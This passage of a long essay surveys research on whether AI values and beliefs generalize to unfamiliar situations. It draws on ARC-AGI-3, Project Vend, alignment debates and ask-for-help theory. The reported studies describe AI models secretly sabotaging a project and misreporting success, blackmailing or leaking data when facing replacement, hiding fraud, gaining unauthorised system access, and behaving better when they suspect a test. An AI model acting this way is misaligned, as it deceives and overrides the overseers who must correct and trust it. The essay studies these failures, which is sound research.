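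Even when a mistake kills no one, observation can fail to correct the false belief behind it in time. Armies have kept outdated tactics for decades because only a war could show that they no longer worked. Errors also accumulate during the delay. If 500 cities use the same AI adviser, each makes one decision a week, and results take two years to appear, the cities will have made 52,000 decisions based on the same false belief before anyone can detect it. The people who interpret the results may be no better prepared than the AI. MIRI points out that programmers and operators will also be in unfamiliar territory, where their usual methods may stop working.

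### Evidence from unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well an AI can correct its beliefs in a place it has never seen. The player gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan its moves. The games require no specialised knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Its post *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% in September.

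That last figure comes from the Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In this harness, which ARC Prize uses for like-for-like comparisons between companies, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra's best score with the Provider Adapter was 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, wrongly compared this score with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness.

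Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Keeping what it had already worked out seems to have mattered more than extra reasoning, although the adapter changes more than one thing at once.

The model also needed little trial and error. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, taken the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing much more exploration than people.

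In a separate set-up where it could write and run code, Astra built tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding its way, then added programs for combat, for the patrols' movements, and for checking its predictions against what it observed. The human testers had no such tools, so their results can't be fairly compared with Astra's. But the checking program is good evidence that a current model can, without instructions, set up the regular comparison of predictions with results that the flood-barrier adviser needs.

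The conditions were favourable, however. ARC Prize says the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The same move in the same position always has the same result, and a wrong move usually does little harm. The adviser has to deal with campaigners who change their behaviour in response to its reports, so what it learns about them may stop being true.

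### An AI that runs a shop

An AI that runs a small business has to deal with real people who want things from it. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they named Claudius, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs' staff stocked the shop.

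The shop lost money. Claudius often quoted prices without checking its costs, and the steepest fall in the shop's net value came from a large purchase of metal cubes that it sold at a loss. Claudius did not act on an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

People told Claudius about some of its mistakes, but it did not reliably learn from them. One employee questioned why it offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

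Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in to customers because its training had made it a helpful assistant. Agreeing to what a person asks usually serves that person well in a conversation, but it can bankrupt a shop. The experiment can't show whether agreeing was an intermediate aim that had stopped serving its purpose or whether the fault lay in what the model valued.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes a clear improvement. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item, and it could check prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. One of the most effective changes was Anthropic's instruction to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and Claudius opened shops in New York and London.

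An AI manager, Seymour Cash, helped much less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. It also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Much of the generosity had moved elsewhere, so the drop in discounts helped profit less than it seemed to. Anthropic thinks the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model, which is a reason for caution about using one copy of a model to supervise another.

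Claudius also remained easy to fool and ignorant of some laws. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both AIs were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

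The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which made the job easier. Models newer than Sonnet 4.5 might well avoid many of these mistakes.

Even if Claudius had run its shop flawlessly, that would be little evidence of how it would perform in a transformed society. The job was new to Claudius, but its training data described wholesalers, discounts and wages at length. Its shop, a single refrigerator, was also too small to change the economy around it. If one model ran a million shops, suppliers and customers would adapt to its habits.

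People nearby already knew what Claudius had got wrong. An employee could warn it about the onion contract because Congress had banned such contracts in 1958, after traders cornered the market and then crashed the price. In a transformed society, an AI could propose a similarly harmful contract before anyone had seen the harm or passed a law against it.

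## Whether trained values carry over: the arguments and the experiments

Unlike false beliefs, wrong values may not show until the world changes. For years, researchers arguing about how likely this is had little evidence except analogies, mostly with human evolution. Now they can also train a language model on one kind of situation and test it in another.

### Motives that happened to fit

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares set out the pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Training strengthens whatever in a model leads to highly rated behaviour. They expect this to produce a tangle of strange drives, none of which is what the developers intended. These drives would lead to good behaviour in training, much as "go right" led to the coin in CoinRun.

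Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic and later co-wrote Claude's constitution, replied to the book at length. He says its argument depends on some of these drives being open-ended, meaning that more resources would always satisfy them a little better. An AI with many drives will probably have at least one like this, so it will always gain something from more matter, energy and power. A very capable AI could then reshape the world around a goal that people don't share. Even a nearly correct goal might not help, because the world that best satisfies a slightly wrong goal can be worthless by the right one.

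Yudkowsky and Soares aren't reassured by the good behaviour of present AIs. They accept that these AIs only occasionally encounter situations radically unlike their training, but they expect a superintelligent AI to encounter them constantly, because its greater intelligence would give it more options.

People who doubt that trained values will carry over like to compare training with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on more of their genes. A taste for sweet food and a desire for sex helped our ancestors do this. After people invented ice cream and condoms, the same drives led less reliably to more descendants, and it became obvious that people had never been aiming at genetic success.

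### An AI that keeps revising its own ideas

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks natural selection is too unlike AI training to support detailed conclusions. He instead imagines an intelligent designer who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them learning brains and drives such as an aversion to pain, a liking for sweet food when hungry, and curiosity. She tests her design in the Africa of that time, adjusts it until people behave as she hoped, and then leaves.

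When the designer comes back today, some people take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Others satisfy their curiosity by exploring imaginary landscapes on a screen. Hardly anyone would pay to become a sperm donor, although it would be an excellent way to spread their genes. In the story, the designer stands for AI developers, and human drives stand for the signals they use in training.

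Nobody retrained humanity while the designer was away, and human brains stayed much the same. Byrnes attributes the change to three abilities working together: people come up with new ideas, judge which ones make sense, and build permanently on the ones that do. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will know more mathematics when they come out. Each new idea gives people new options and new ways of describing the world, so they keep creating distribution shifts for themselves. An AI with the same three abilities would do this too, and its developers might be as surprised by the result as the designer was.

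Byrnes wrote when OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was still new. He thought no public model had this combination to any significant degree, because what a model worked out in one session did not permanently change what it knew. Models have improved much since then, so this judgement may be out of date. But his main argument doesn't depend on it. If an AI can revise its ideas without limit, the good behaviour of models that can't is weak evidence about how it will behave.

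Optimists reply that an agent's values can cover things it can't yet do. Most people don't know how to make a new plague, but they already oppose making one. Likewise, an AI that wants to do what people would approve of could apply that motive in fields it hasn't yet mastered. Byrnes agrees that a robust motive would work this way, but he doubts that training will produce one that still holds after the AI has repeatedly changed its concepts and options.

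Developers can also watch an AI continuously, whereas the designer was away for 100,000 years. Byrnes considers this an important difference, but he doesn't expect people to stay involved in every step once AIs can make discoveries without them.

### Which human drives survived

A reader of Byrnes's argument pointed out that civilisation left much of human motivation intact. People still avoid pain and injury, even from new dangers such as cars. The reader expected an AI's aversion to killing people to last too, because nearly all AI training would reinforce it. The reader thought such an AI might do many strange things, but wouldn't exterminate humanity to use our atoms for something else.

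Pain usually follows damage to the body, whether a lion or a car causes it, so avoiding pain still protects people. Sweetness used to be a good sign of nourishing food, but manufacturers can now add it to almost anything. This comparison suggests that a drive carries over to new situations if its trigger stays connected to its purpose. If an AI learned to recognise harm by people's complaints, that sign would become unreliable once the AI could stop the complaints without stopping the harm. We can't predict from the analogy which triggers an AI will learn.

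Byrnes claims only that the designer would be surprised if people replaced their DNA with some cancer-proof molecule. Whether she failed also depends on what she wanted, since she might be delighted that people had survived or appalled that the DNA was gone.

Carlsmith's more basic objection to the analogy is that natural selection could not have given our ancestors the goal of genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. Language models learn what people mean by "honest" and "helpful" from pretraining, before most of their value training begins, so their motives can refer to these concepts. Developers can also deliberately search for bad motives and train against them.

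### How good a motive has to be

A model can understand honesty perfectly without caring about it. Carlsmith accepts this, but he thinks learning human concepts early makes human-like motives more likely. He also thinks people who worry about AI often count the evidence unfairly. Many treated the erratic behaviour of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that alignment is hard. If that behaviour counts as evidence, the rarity of such incidents should also count as a sign that alignment is easier than they feared. Real use is more varied than training, so good behaviour in real use is some evidence of good generalization.

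He adds that when models have misbehaved, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful, playing a familiar character, or surviving. When he wrote, he had not yet seen a convincing case of a model going rogue to pursue a truly alien goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

Good behaviour by present models counts against the pessimists' theory only if the theory made that behaviour less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange drives to produce good behaviour in most present situations, so another year of it is little evidence against their view. But then present models also give the theory little support.

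Carlsmith mainly argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, not one that pursues a long-term goal as hard as possible. He grants that the second kind would be disastrous if its goal were slightly wrong, but he thinks the first kind can be safe with much less accurate motives. His argument doesn't require those motives to be human-like.

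Carlsmith compares two tasks for an image classifier whose concept of a cat is slightly off. The classifier can still recognise nearly all ordinary photographs of cats, including many unlike those it was trained on. But if someone searches for the image it rates as most catlike, the result may not look like a cat to anyone else. Carlsmith thinks refusing to seize power is more like recognising cats than like finding the most catlike image. An honest person rules out lying and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest act available. Two honest people can also disagree about some odd cases without either being dangerous.

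According to Carlsmith, pessimists have argued that slightly wrong long-term goals are catastrophic, but no one has made a comparable case about slightly wrong motives for refusing power. I think he is right that the two claims need separate arguments. But how wrong those motives can safely be depends on how hard the AI looks for a way around them, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose an AI fails to recognise 1% of the plans that people would call seizing power, and that its errors are independent. If it considers a single such plan, there is a 1% chance that it will see nothing wrong. If it wants the result badly enough to go through *n* such plans, the chance that at least one gets past its own objection is

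1 − 0.99^n

This is about 10% for 10 plans, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Carlsmith calls this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor" and considers it one of the two biggest difficulties for his view. The other is giving the refusal the right weight. If the weight is too low, a large enough prize will outweigh it, and if it is too high, the AI will be too timid to be useful.

Carlsmith's answer is partly to limit the number of plans available to the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an AI could take over with so little effort or risk that even a small desire for power would be enough. If there are only a few possible routes, and a failed attempt would leave the AI much worse off, it may not try even though taking over would satisfy one of its drives. This is much more plausible for AIs of intermediate ability than for a superintelligence. Carlsmith mainly has intermediate AIs in mind,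 and he hopes they will help make their successors safe.

He concedes to the other side that an AI might deceive its developers about how it will behave later, and that its concept of lying might stop applying properly when its picture of the world changes. He also grants that strange motives are harder to predict, and that AIs that could destroy the world must be far more reliable than image classifiers. He thinks that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives might work, but that people should try very hard to avoid it.

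His view faces another difficulty in a transformed society, where the AI would have to recognise a seizure of power after the forms of power have changed. Almost any current model could identify a military coup, but it is much less clear whether registering two million copies of one voter helps that voter seize power or respects the copies' rights.

### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

After Claude 4's failures in agentic tests, Kutasov and colleagues studied which kinds of value training carry over from chat to agentic settings. They used three fictional tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The researchers then trained versions of it on different data.

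| Further training | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in situations like the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with answers that also reasoned about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

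The plain examples all showed an AI resisting a temptation very like those in the tests, but they helped only a little. To get the better answers, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about acting well, and it wrote more about why it was declining. They then removed those instructions from the training data.

The advice set looks much less like the tests. The user has the dilemma, and the model uses no tools and has nothing to lose. Yet it matched the results of a test-like set 28 times its size. This depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

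Comparing the better answers with the plain ones can't show how much of the gain came from their reasoning, because the most effective instructions also told the model to be transparent and to leave final decisions to people. The researchers turned off the model's extended thinking for this data, so "reasoning" here means the explanation it wrote for the user.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in its tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on situations like the tests. Developers who fix failures one at a time in this way could get excellent test results but little protection in new situations.

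Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect the model then treated the scenario as a dramatic story and acted like an AI in fiction. Even after further training on the constitution, models answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. If good values belong partly to a character, they may weaken whenever the model stops playing that character, which a new kind of job could easily cause.

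### Choosing between values that fit the same examples

If reasons help, it may be because they clarify which of several possible values a model's training examples are meant to teach. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, using a method that adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model reads machine-written documents about its model spec.

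In their toy experiment, two copies of a small Llama model learned the same preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or just a taste in cheese. Before this training, one copy had read documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other had read documents that attributed them to attachment to America. Afterwards, the first copy consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second was more likely to support pro-American political positions.

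This works well for a small case of underdetermination, but the researchers could write those documents only because they already knew which value they wanted. Where people have not decided what a principle means, as with one vote for each person in a city of copies, no one knows what explanation to write. The concept in the explanation may also stop fitting the situation. A model that values affordable things would need a new understanding of affordability in a society where almost everything was free.

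Li and colleagues then tried a more serious test, in which a model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking data or endangering an employee. None of the model's example conversations involved tools or were as long or complicated as this test.

| Model | Original misconduct | Examples with written reasoning | Spec documents and examples |
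|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples did nearly as well alone. The combination also needed far fewer examples, about a fortieth as many for Qwen2.5-32B to reach a similar result. With very large numbers of examples, however, written reasoning alone also brought Qwen3-32B close to zero, so the documents may add little for developers who can train on that many.

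The test was also closer to training than the change of setting suggests, because the researchers had designed this spec to address self-preservation. It explained how a fear of termination can distort judgement, and it borrowed Buddhist ideas about accepting impermanence. Although the email scenario was new to the model, its training had covered the temptation in that scenario at length.

### Rules and explained principles

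Developers disagree about whether a spec should mostly give rules or mostly explain values. Anthropic prefers to explain values, but supporters of detailed rules think they are vague and that a model could interpret them too freely in a new situation.

Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules, using the same amount of training for each. The first stated only the rules, the second added the reasons behind them, and the third added many more detailed rules to match the second in length. Both longer specs led to less misconduct than the rules alone.

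The clearest difference was in what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with many detailed subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This gives modest support to explained principles. Someone who knows why a rule exists can see that a clever reading defeats its purpose, and the same seems true of these models. But detailed rules helped as well, and the difference on the newer model was only two percentage points. We also can't tell from five rules and two models which approach is better in a transformed society. Detailed rules might become outdated sooner, because each one describes a particular circumstance, but reasons can become outdated too if they depend on background facts that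 have changed.

### When documents made little difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. Researchers trained one copy of a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three copies then received the same reasoning training, mostly on mathematics and code.

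On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. In more varied conversations, the copy given documents about good AIs and the copy given documents about bad AIs scored about the same on most tests, and both usually did at least as well as the copy given neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy given documents about bad AIs did best. On agentic tests, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

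OpenAI suggests that any documents about AI behaviour may make the topic more prominent to a model, which could make good conduct easier to learn in later training. If so, the model did not acquire the values of well-behaved AIs by reading about them.

Anthropic reported seemingly contradictory results, but its experiments differed from OpenAI's in important ways. Kutasov and colleagues cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In separate runs, the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's documents described a whole character and its reasons, while OpenAI's were mostly scenarios in which an AI chose one action over another. OpenAI also left out safety training to measure the documents' effect alone, and Li and colleagues found that documents work best when examples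 of good conduct follow them.

It seems that stories and explanations can help, but only in the right combination with other training, and no one can yet predict which combinations will work. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why teaching the constitution through documents works better than teaching it through conversations.

### How training one value changes others

Training on one narrow behaviour can change many others. In 2025, Jan Betley and others described **emergent misalignment**, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. OpenAI drew on this and later work to build tests for harmful advice, false statements and talk of seeking power, most of which nobody had trained the models to produce.

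This is alarming, but it also suggests that models learn general dispositions as well as separate habits, in which case good training might spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic situations, and its conduct improved on dozens of tests, including in fields that the training had not covered. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models* reports that training with no health or science data still improved results on health tests. The model also became harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or later harmful training.

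Training a model on a desirable value can have bad side effects, however. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite evidence that training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They set out to predict such effects. They trained copies of four models, each copy on one of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how each copy behaved in 11,188 invented situations where two values conflict.

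Let *a* be how well the original model follows some other value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a′* how well it does so after the training. The effect of the training on that value is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

If training a model to be honest raises its fairness score from 0.4 to 0.7, G is 0.5, because the training closed half of the remaining gap. If the score falls from 0.4 to 0.3, G is −0.25.

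Liu and colleagues predicted G much better from the model's internal activity than from descriptions of the two values. They recorded this activity for answers that followed each value and answers that went against it, and used the difference to represent the value. The similarity between these representations had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with only 0.05 for the similarity between descriptions. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty.

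A correlation of 0.45 is useful for choosing which combinations of values to test, but far too low to replace testing. The result for descriptions matters more for anyone writing a constitution, because two values that seem closely related as written may not be related in the model. A developer therefore can't tell from the text alone how training on one value will affect the rest. The measurements also cover only values that people have already named, in situations that a present-day model can describe.

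### Misconduct in newer models

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic tests, but they say this doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in models from six companies and found several.

One of their invented scenarios is unusually relevant to distribution shift because it raises a new moral question. An AI works as a researcher on a project to remove a model's capacity for introspection. The AI has objected that the model would no longer be able to say that it withdraws its consent. The project leader has overruled the objection and restricted what the AI can post.

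In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the procedure would run without removing anything. It then reported that everything had gone well, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked detailed questions. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once. Many of the others stopped or altered the work but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in two.

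People may reasonably disagree about whether the project was wrong, but they can still judge secret sabotage, which nearly all the models avoided. This is some evidence for Carlsmith's view that a refusal to do certain things can hold even when the surrounding moral question is unsettled. The evidence is limited because a model with no secret sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16%, based on the same kind of 95% interval the researchers used. The researchers also adjusted the scenario to provoke particular models, including Gemini, so the results don't rank the models fairly.

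In another scenario, a company founder is hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent them the misleading figure and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, though it refused to invent the board's approval. In a second run it refused to send the figure, and in a third it warned the investors without telling the founder. Fraud is a familiar moral problem, so if a model's response to it varies this much with small details, the weakness may show up before society is transformed.

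Some failures have also happened outside simulations. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It found three of them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a cybersecurity test. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 are both newer than the model that scored 0%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, and also identifies motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as problems with the models.

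### What today's scenarios can test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* reports that Claude Opus 4 misbehaved in 55% of the cases where it said it thought the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it thought someone was evaluating it. If these rates stayed the same but a later version recognised 90% of tests instead of 30%, its measured rate of misbehaviour would fall from about 40% to 11%, even though it behaved no better in situations it believed were real.

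The comparison doesn't prove that recognising a test caused the better behaviour, because runs in which the model was suspicious may have differed in other ways. In the study by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini didn't behave better when it was suspicious. In 12 of 20 runs it said that the scenario might be a test, and it secretly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12, compared with four of the other eight. Choosing only transcripts where the model voiced no suspicion doesn't remove the problem, because a model can suspect a test without saying so.

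Even if no model could tell it was being tested, these experiments would still be limited because present-day people, or models that learned from them, wrote all the scenarios and decided which answers were right. Everyone involved already knew that blackmail is wrong, and a model that blackmails an engineer almost certainly knows it too. The experiments therefore mostly test whether models act on values they already understand. They show much less about whether a model would work out what people should want when nobody has decided.

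Researchers could test a model by putting it in charge of the electoral register in a city where voters have been copied. They couldn't grade its decision on whether to register the copies, because there is no agreed answer. But they could check whether it detected that its instructions no longer settled the question, whether it reported this to anyone, and whether it registered the copies before people had a chance to discuss the issue.

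## Recognising unfamiliar situations, acting cautiously and asking for help

An AI that can't work out what people want in a new situation may still avoid harm if it notices the problem and asks. Plaut bases a research agenda on this idea in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. He thinks developers should accept that distribution shift is inevitable, train AI systems to detect it, and have them act cautiously when they do.

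His main example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a work surface that held only mugs and ingredients. In use, it finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data fit all three. A robot that generalized better would still lack the information it needs. Developers could add vases to the training data, but they can't add every object a robot might meet, because some won't have been invented yet. Constant supervision would take too many people as the number of robots grows, and a person may be too slow to check each action before it happens. A second AI could check faster, but it might misjudge the vase too.

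A robot that runs on a modern language model would probably avoid breaking the vase, because the model's pretraining data contain plenty of text about vases and their owners. But pretraining text can't settle questions on which people disagree.

### The case for wider training

*Broadening the training set for alignment* makes a good case for covering more situations in advance. It uses the example of a neural network trained to recognise objects such as forks, and compares the training data to an island. A new fork of a familiar design, seen from a familiar angle, is near the shore. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below, is far out at sea. If the network learned from forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is in a lake, surrounded by training data. A fork with six is in a bay, because only the number of tines is unfamiliar. All of these are out of distribution, but the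 network should have a much better chance of recognising a fork in the lake than one far out at sea.

On this view, a developer who trains a chatbot and hopes that it could run the world is relying on it in situations far from its training. The post suggests generating many training scenarios about the decisions that matter most. In one, a user argues convincingly that the AI must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the AI realises that it could influence people so that the world runs in a way nearly everyone would prefer. Developers would vary the details and reward good decisions. These scenarios could be a small share of all training, so they would add little to its cost, and the AI would no longer have to extrapolate from small tasks to huge ones.

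This seems worth doing, but it works only where developers know which decision is right. The post advises them to think carefully about how they want a system to treat edge cases, which is much harder when the case is two million copied voters than when it is a fork with six tines.

The author also worries about training an AI to reach particular conclusions about its own goals. If the rest of its training pushed it towards other goals, an AI that reasons well might eventually decide those conclusions were false. One reader commented that developers had already tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that it had made the model more aware that it was being tested. Another asked how anyone could tell where familiar situations end for a language model, and the author replied that nobody really knows. A model may have one concept of honesty in general and another of honesty when someone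 can check, and training could strengthen the wrong one.

### When an AI should ask

Suppose an AI is considering an action that is good with probability *p* and otherwise does harm *c*. Asking a person costs *k* in time and attention, and the answer is reliable, which is itself a large assumption. If the AI acts alone, the expected harm is (1 − p)c. If it asks, it pays *k* and avoids the harm. It should therefore act alone only when

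(1 − p)c < k, or equivalently p > 1 − k/c

An AI can be nearly sure that it is right and still have good reason to ask. If a mistake would be ten times as bad as asking, the AI should be more than 90% sure before it acts without asking. If a mistake would be 1,000 times as bad, that threshold rises to 99.9%.

The AI could also do nothing. If a good action would bring a benefit *b*, doing nothing has an expected loss of *pb*. With *b* = 5*k* and *c* = 1,000*k*, the AI should do nothing if *p* is below 20%, ask if *p* is between 20% and 99.9%, and act without asking only if *p* is above 99.9%.

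All this depends on *p* being accurate. Suppose an AI puts *p* at 99.95% for a class of decisions that it actually gets right 95% of the time. It will act alone, and with c = 1,000k the expected harm is 50k, compared with k for asking.

A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 95% probability are correct 95% of the time. Plaut and two colleagues tested the calibration of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability each model gave its top answer. The models were well calibrated after pretraining but poorly calibrated after fine-tuning for chat, and more capable chat models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. Fine-tuning for chat therefore makes the probabilities that the rule depends on less reliable.

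Chat models still tended to give higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. A developer who found that answers given a 99.95% probability were right only 95% of the time could correct for the overconfidence. But measuring it requires similar questions with known answers, which nobody has for situations that don't exist yet.

The rule also depends on the AI wanting the answer. Plaut accepts that a misaligned AI would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends his approach as part of training, not as a way to catch a misaligned system later. He hopes to produce an AI that is unsure of its true objective and so would have a reason to ask.

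### A proof that asking can prevent catastrophe

Most theories of machine learning assume that a system can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything and see what works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop this assumption. Their paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, studies an agent that faces *T* situations in turn. Each time, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Write μₜ for the chance that it avoids catastrophe in round *t*, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of getting through all the rounds is the product

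μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

If an agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds, its chance of avoiding it in all of them is about 37%. The agent never observes μₜ, its chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round minus its own.

To learn anything about situations in which it hasn't asked, the agent needs some link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, then for any other situation *x′*

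| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between *x* and *x′*)

An action the mentor took in a similar situation is nearly as safe in the current one, but becomes less reliable as the two situations differ more.

If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks for help at a rate shrinking towards zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. This means that in the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and the right action in one gives no information about the right action in another. An agent that has asked about few of the sections has to guess in the rest.

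Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where catastrophes don't occur. Their algorithm works roughly as follows.

1. Keep a set of candidate policies, each with a weight. With a small probability, ask the mentor however familiar the situation looks, and lower the weights of the candidates that would have acted differently.
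2. Otherwise, pick a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights, and see which action it recommends.
3. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it isn't similar enough, ask.
4. If it is, take the action.

The weights limit how often the agent makes mistakes. The agent acts alone only if the mentor did the same thing in a similar case, and this similarity check limits how bad a mistake can be.

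Let *n* be the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most about T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question is at most about T^(−1/(4n+2)). Both approach zero as T grows, so the agent eventually becomes almost as safe as the mentor while hardly ever asking.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. To halve the bound on the share of questions, the agent needs 64 times as many rounds if *n* is 1, and over four trillion times as many if *n* is 10. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent might do much better. Plaut says the algorithms from this line of work aren't meant for practical use. He values them as support for a general strategy of following a standard method but asking when a situation is unfamiliar. He and other colleagues have since proved a related result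 for agents whose actions can change their surroundings permanently.

Several of the assumptions would be hard to meet with human values. The guarantee is only relative to a mentor who is always available and follows one fixed policy. If people's views change, the agent can't safely stop asking questions, because the old answers go out of date.

Measuring similarity is also difficult. Plaut gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. They look almost the same, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to place them far apart. Similarly, a copied voter's application to the electoral register might differ from an ordinary one in a single line. An agent that weights every line equally would treat the two as almost the same and register the copy without asking. The proof requires only that some suitable description exists, but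 the agent must still compute distances perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

### Acting cautiously with nobody to ask

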